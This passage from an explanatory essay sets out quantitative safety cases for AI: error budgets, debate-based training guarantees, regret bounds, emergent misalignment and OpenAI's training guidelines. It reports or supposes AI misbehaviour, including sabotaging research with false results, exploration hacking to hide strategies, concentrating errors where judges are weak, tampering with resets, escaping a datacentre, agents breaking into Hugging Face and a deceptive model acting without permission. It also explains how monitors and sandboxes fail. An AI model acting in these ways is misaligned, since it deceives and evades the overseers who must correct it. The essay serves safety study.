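Suppose the insurer tests its model on 30,000 random questions and finds no seriously harmful answers. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on such questions is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Suppose also that the total variation distance between the test questions and customers' questions is 0.01. This could add failures on another 1 in 100 questions, so the limit in use is

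0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101

The shift contributes 100 times as much to the total as the test does, so running ten times as many clean tests would lower the total only from 1.01% to 1.001%.

To make the two contributions equal, the insurer would have to show the distance is at most 0.0001. Even if the only difference is the share of questions about travel insurance, using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate that share to within 0.0001 takes about 184 million customer questions.

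A fuller budget also allows for grading errors and attackers:

| Source of failures | Assumption | Failures added per million uses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Failures too rare to appear in the test | The test questions are a random sample | 100 |
| Failures the automated judge missed | The judge catches at least half | 100 |
| Change in the questions | The distance is at most 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Attackers | They send at most 0.1% of questions and always succeed | 1,000 |
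| Total | | 11,200 |

The 95% confidence accounts only for random error in sampling the test questions. If there is also a 10% chance that the distance is larger than 0.01, the total could be wrong with probability up to 15%.

The figure for the shift is a worst case. If the model fails on at most a tenth of the extra questions of the kinds that became more common, the shift adds at most 1,000 failures. The insurer can leave the shift out of the budget altogether if it grades 30,000 random questions from real use and finds no failures.

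That evidence is available only after people have started using the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that new kinds of failure appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and that existing evaluations had not captured them. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

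### Guarantees for a training method

Every figure in the budget depends on someone recognising a harmful answer, which is difficult if the model is better at the task than its graders. AISI's researchers therefore want guarantees for the training method instead of the finished model. An asymptotic guarantee is an argument that, given enough data and training, the method produces a model that behaves as intended in all but a fraction ε of cases.

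Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a company that wants to use a slightly superhuman model for AI research. The main worry is that the model will sabotage the research by reporting false results. The company trains the model through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The debate follows one line of argument down to a claim simple enough for a simulated human judge to decide. The rewards should make honesty the best strategy for both copies.

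The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought both copies close to their best possible strategies, a state called an approximate global equilibrium.
2. In that state, the model is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, the estimator might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. The training curve would then flatten as if the model had nothing left to learn. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but they suggest several approaches. One is to hold the prover fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward barely falls,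 that is some evidence that it was already playing as well as it could.

Nobody can check the second claim against correct answers, so the argument compares debate with an imaginary procedure in which judges rule on every possible argument and counterargument. This procedure would take far too many resources to run. A proof would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, and a separate argument would have to show that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The proof could fail if the prover can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither copy can find in a reasonable time. The new debate method is meant to avoid this, but it gives no answer when small changes in the probabilities would change the result. Giving no answer is safe, but the method is useless if such questions are common.

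The human judges may also share biases. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds of training, but systematic ones teach the model to give wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### When the model chooses where to fail

Buhl and colleagues at AISI caution that a capable model might control where the remaining failures occur. They are most concerned about a model that schemes to do harm in exactly the cases where the human judges can't catch it.

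The bound on the error rate still holds for such a model, but converting that rate into harm is difficult. A standard bound has no term for how much harm each error causes, so people usually assume that the errors are a random sample of all cases.

Two models can have the same failure rate and satisfy the same bound but put very different amounts of money at risk. Suppose one in 10,000 of the insurer's questions decides a payment of £1 million and the others decide payments of £100. A model that fails at random on one question in 10,000 puts an average of about 2 pence at risk per question. A model that fails on all the £1 million questions and no others puts an average of £100 at risk per question, 5,000 times as much.

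An agent that takes many actions can also concentrate its errors in some projects without raising its average error rate. Suppose a research project involves 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the agent makes 20 or more in about 0.3% of projects, and they would rarely fit together into a plan. But an agent that makes no errors in half its projects and 20 chosen errors in each of the others sabotages half its projects while still averaging ten errors per project.

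In general, the share of projects that a model can sabotage is at most εn/Z, where ε is the error rate, n is the number of actions per project, and Z is the number of bad actions needed to sabotage one. Keeping this share below one in a million in the example requires an error rate of at most two in a billion. Showing this with a held-out test would take about 1.5 billion actions with no errors, and the test would be invalid if the model could distinguish it from real work.

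Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming that every error has the worst possible result and limiting what the agent can do. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and returns something like a research paper. The company uses the paper only if it passes several debates about its accuracy. It then resets the datacentre so that errors can't build up from one project to the next. This is a sensible way to handle errors the agent chooses, because nobody has to predict them. It could still fail if the agent interferes with the reset, or slips statements that are misleading but not false into many papers.

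### Average regret and single errors

The third claim depends on online training, in which the company keeps judging the model's answers during use and retrains it at regular intervals. This deals with gradual distribution shift, because the new questions become training data. The resulting guarantee limits regret, the total value lost compared with using a fully aligned model. Up to a constant factor, regret is at most

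ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, k is the number of decisions between retrainings, and T is the total number of decisions. The first term is the loss from adapting to new conditions, and the second is the loss from errors that debate does not correct.

Suppose ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is one in 10,000. Ignoring the constant, regret after 100 million decisions is at most 110,000, or 0.0011 per decision. After 10 billion decisions, the average is at most 0.0002. With further use, this bound on the average keeps falling towards ε′, or 0.0001, but never goes below it.

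A model with a low average error can still make one disastrous decision, such as escaping from its datacentre. Retraining happens after the model has acted, so it can make the mistake less likely to recur but can't undo it. AISI acknowledges that single errors remain possible under online training. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to low-stakes uses, where ρk is small compared with the total value at stake, and they doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will meet this condition.

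One remedy is to let the model abstain. If the insurer's staff handle every £1 million payment themselves, the most a model error can cost falls to £100, and the worst-case average cost falls from £100 to 1 penny per question. Achieving the same reduction by showing that the model fails less often would take 300 million tests without a failure. The insurer can do this easily because it knows the size of each payment in advance, but with a research agent, nobody may know beforehand which step matters most.

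Abstention also has a drawback, because the answers the model withholds are often the difficult ones, and training no longer corrects them. AISI asks whether a model could decline unsafe or uncertain questions while its overseers still learn as much as possible and regret stays bounded. It also asks how to restrict what a model can do in the remaining ε cases, and whether training methods could work on candidate actions before the model carries one out. Buhl and colleagues think checking many candidates could keep the error rate stable without retraining after the fact, but would only partly solve the high-stakes problem.

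### Fine-tuning that changes unrelated behaviour

Online training is a kind of fine-tuning, so the argument needs assurance that correcting a model on one kind of question doesn't make it worse on others. Experiments on emergent misalignment show that this can't be assumed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write computer code with security holes without warning the user. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers, although the training examples contained no such answers. Models trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, did not change in this way. This suggests that the first models had learned something about how to treat people as well as how to write insecure code.

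The effect varies a lot from one question to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for its causes in the training process, the original model and the data. They first tested whether some learning schedules would produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This counts against the idea that broad misalignment is an accident of one training schedule, although other methods might still avoid it.

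Their other results suggest a partial explanation. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated test prompts, so a change learned from code could carry over to other subjects. Activations recorded on the test prompts alone, before fine-tuning, could also predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. The original model therefore seems to influence which answers go wrong.

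None of the usual bounds would have predicted the effect:

- A held-out test on code limits the error on more code from the same source. A model can pass it while becoming hostile in conversation.
- A compression bound for a small adapter covers the same distribution. A short file limits how much the adapter can memorise, but a few numbers can change a model's answers to every question.
- The total variation distance between coding requests and ordinary conversation is close to 1, so the bound for distribution shift allows failure on nearly every question. It would have been equally true if nothing had gone wrong.

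AISI asks whether anyone can calculate an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training during repeated fine-tuning, and knows of no earlier work on this. The forecasts of Zhang and colleagues are a possible starting point, but they carry no guarantee.

A broad test finds the problem much more easily. If a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary questions, 300 random questions will produce at least one harmful answer with 95% probability. The developer has to repeat the test after every round of fine-tuning and include subjects that seem unrelated to the fine-tuning.

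### What developers ask of a safety case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

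The technical measures fall under three headings:

- Alignment training. Developers check the training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit for reward, and track whether the model recognises when someone is testing it. Automated graders can't see its written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there.
- Containment. Developers use snapshots of the model to attack its own sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, and repair the gaps they find. They also keep records of its actions that nobody can alter.
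- Monitoring. A live system looks for misbehaviour and alerts a person on call.

The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the guidelines, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A colleague must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings.

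Several of these measures reduce terms in the regret formula, although none is a theorem. A sandbox lowers ρ, the largest loss that one action can cause, and an automatic pause limits how many decisions the model makes before someone corrects it. For a language model, these terms are easier to change than ε′, which depends on proofs that nobody has completed.

Monitoring can also reduce the number of failures that do harm. If a monitor catches all of 300 random examples of known misbehaviour, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of such cases. If the model fails in one in 10,000 uses, the monitor would then miss a failure in at most about one use in a million. The calculation doesn't apply to new kinds of misbehaviour, or to a model that misbehaves only where the monitor is weak.

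In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the incident showed that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

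This is good evidence that testing and monitoring currently contribute more to a safety argument than theorems do. Tests also led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A bound on the model's pre-training loss would not have revealed either problem. Anthropic likewise thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but it wants a safety case to be clear and checkable, and ideally to bound the probability of catastrophe.

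Critics doubt that good procedures are enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's list but doesn't believe that completing it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would give developers more failures to learn from, since they can't distinguish a model that keeps trying from one that never tries if they record only successful attempts. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the perspective of traditional safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for alignment have moved away from established practice in safety-critical industries.

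Tests and monitors also stop working once neither people nor their tools can recognise a bad answer. A theorem about training would then be much more valuable. Buhl and colleagues don't think their own argument is strong enough to rely on yet. They suggest combining it with independent evidence from the model's behaviour and internal workings, so that the safety case doesn't depend on any one argument being flawless.
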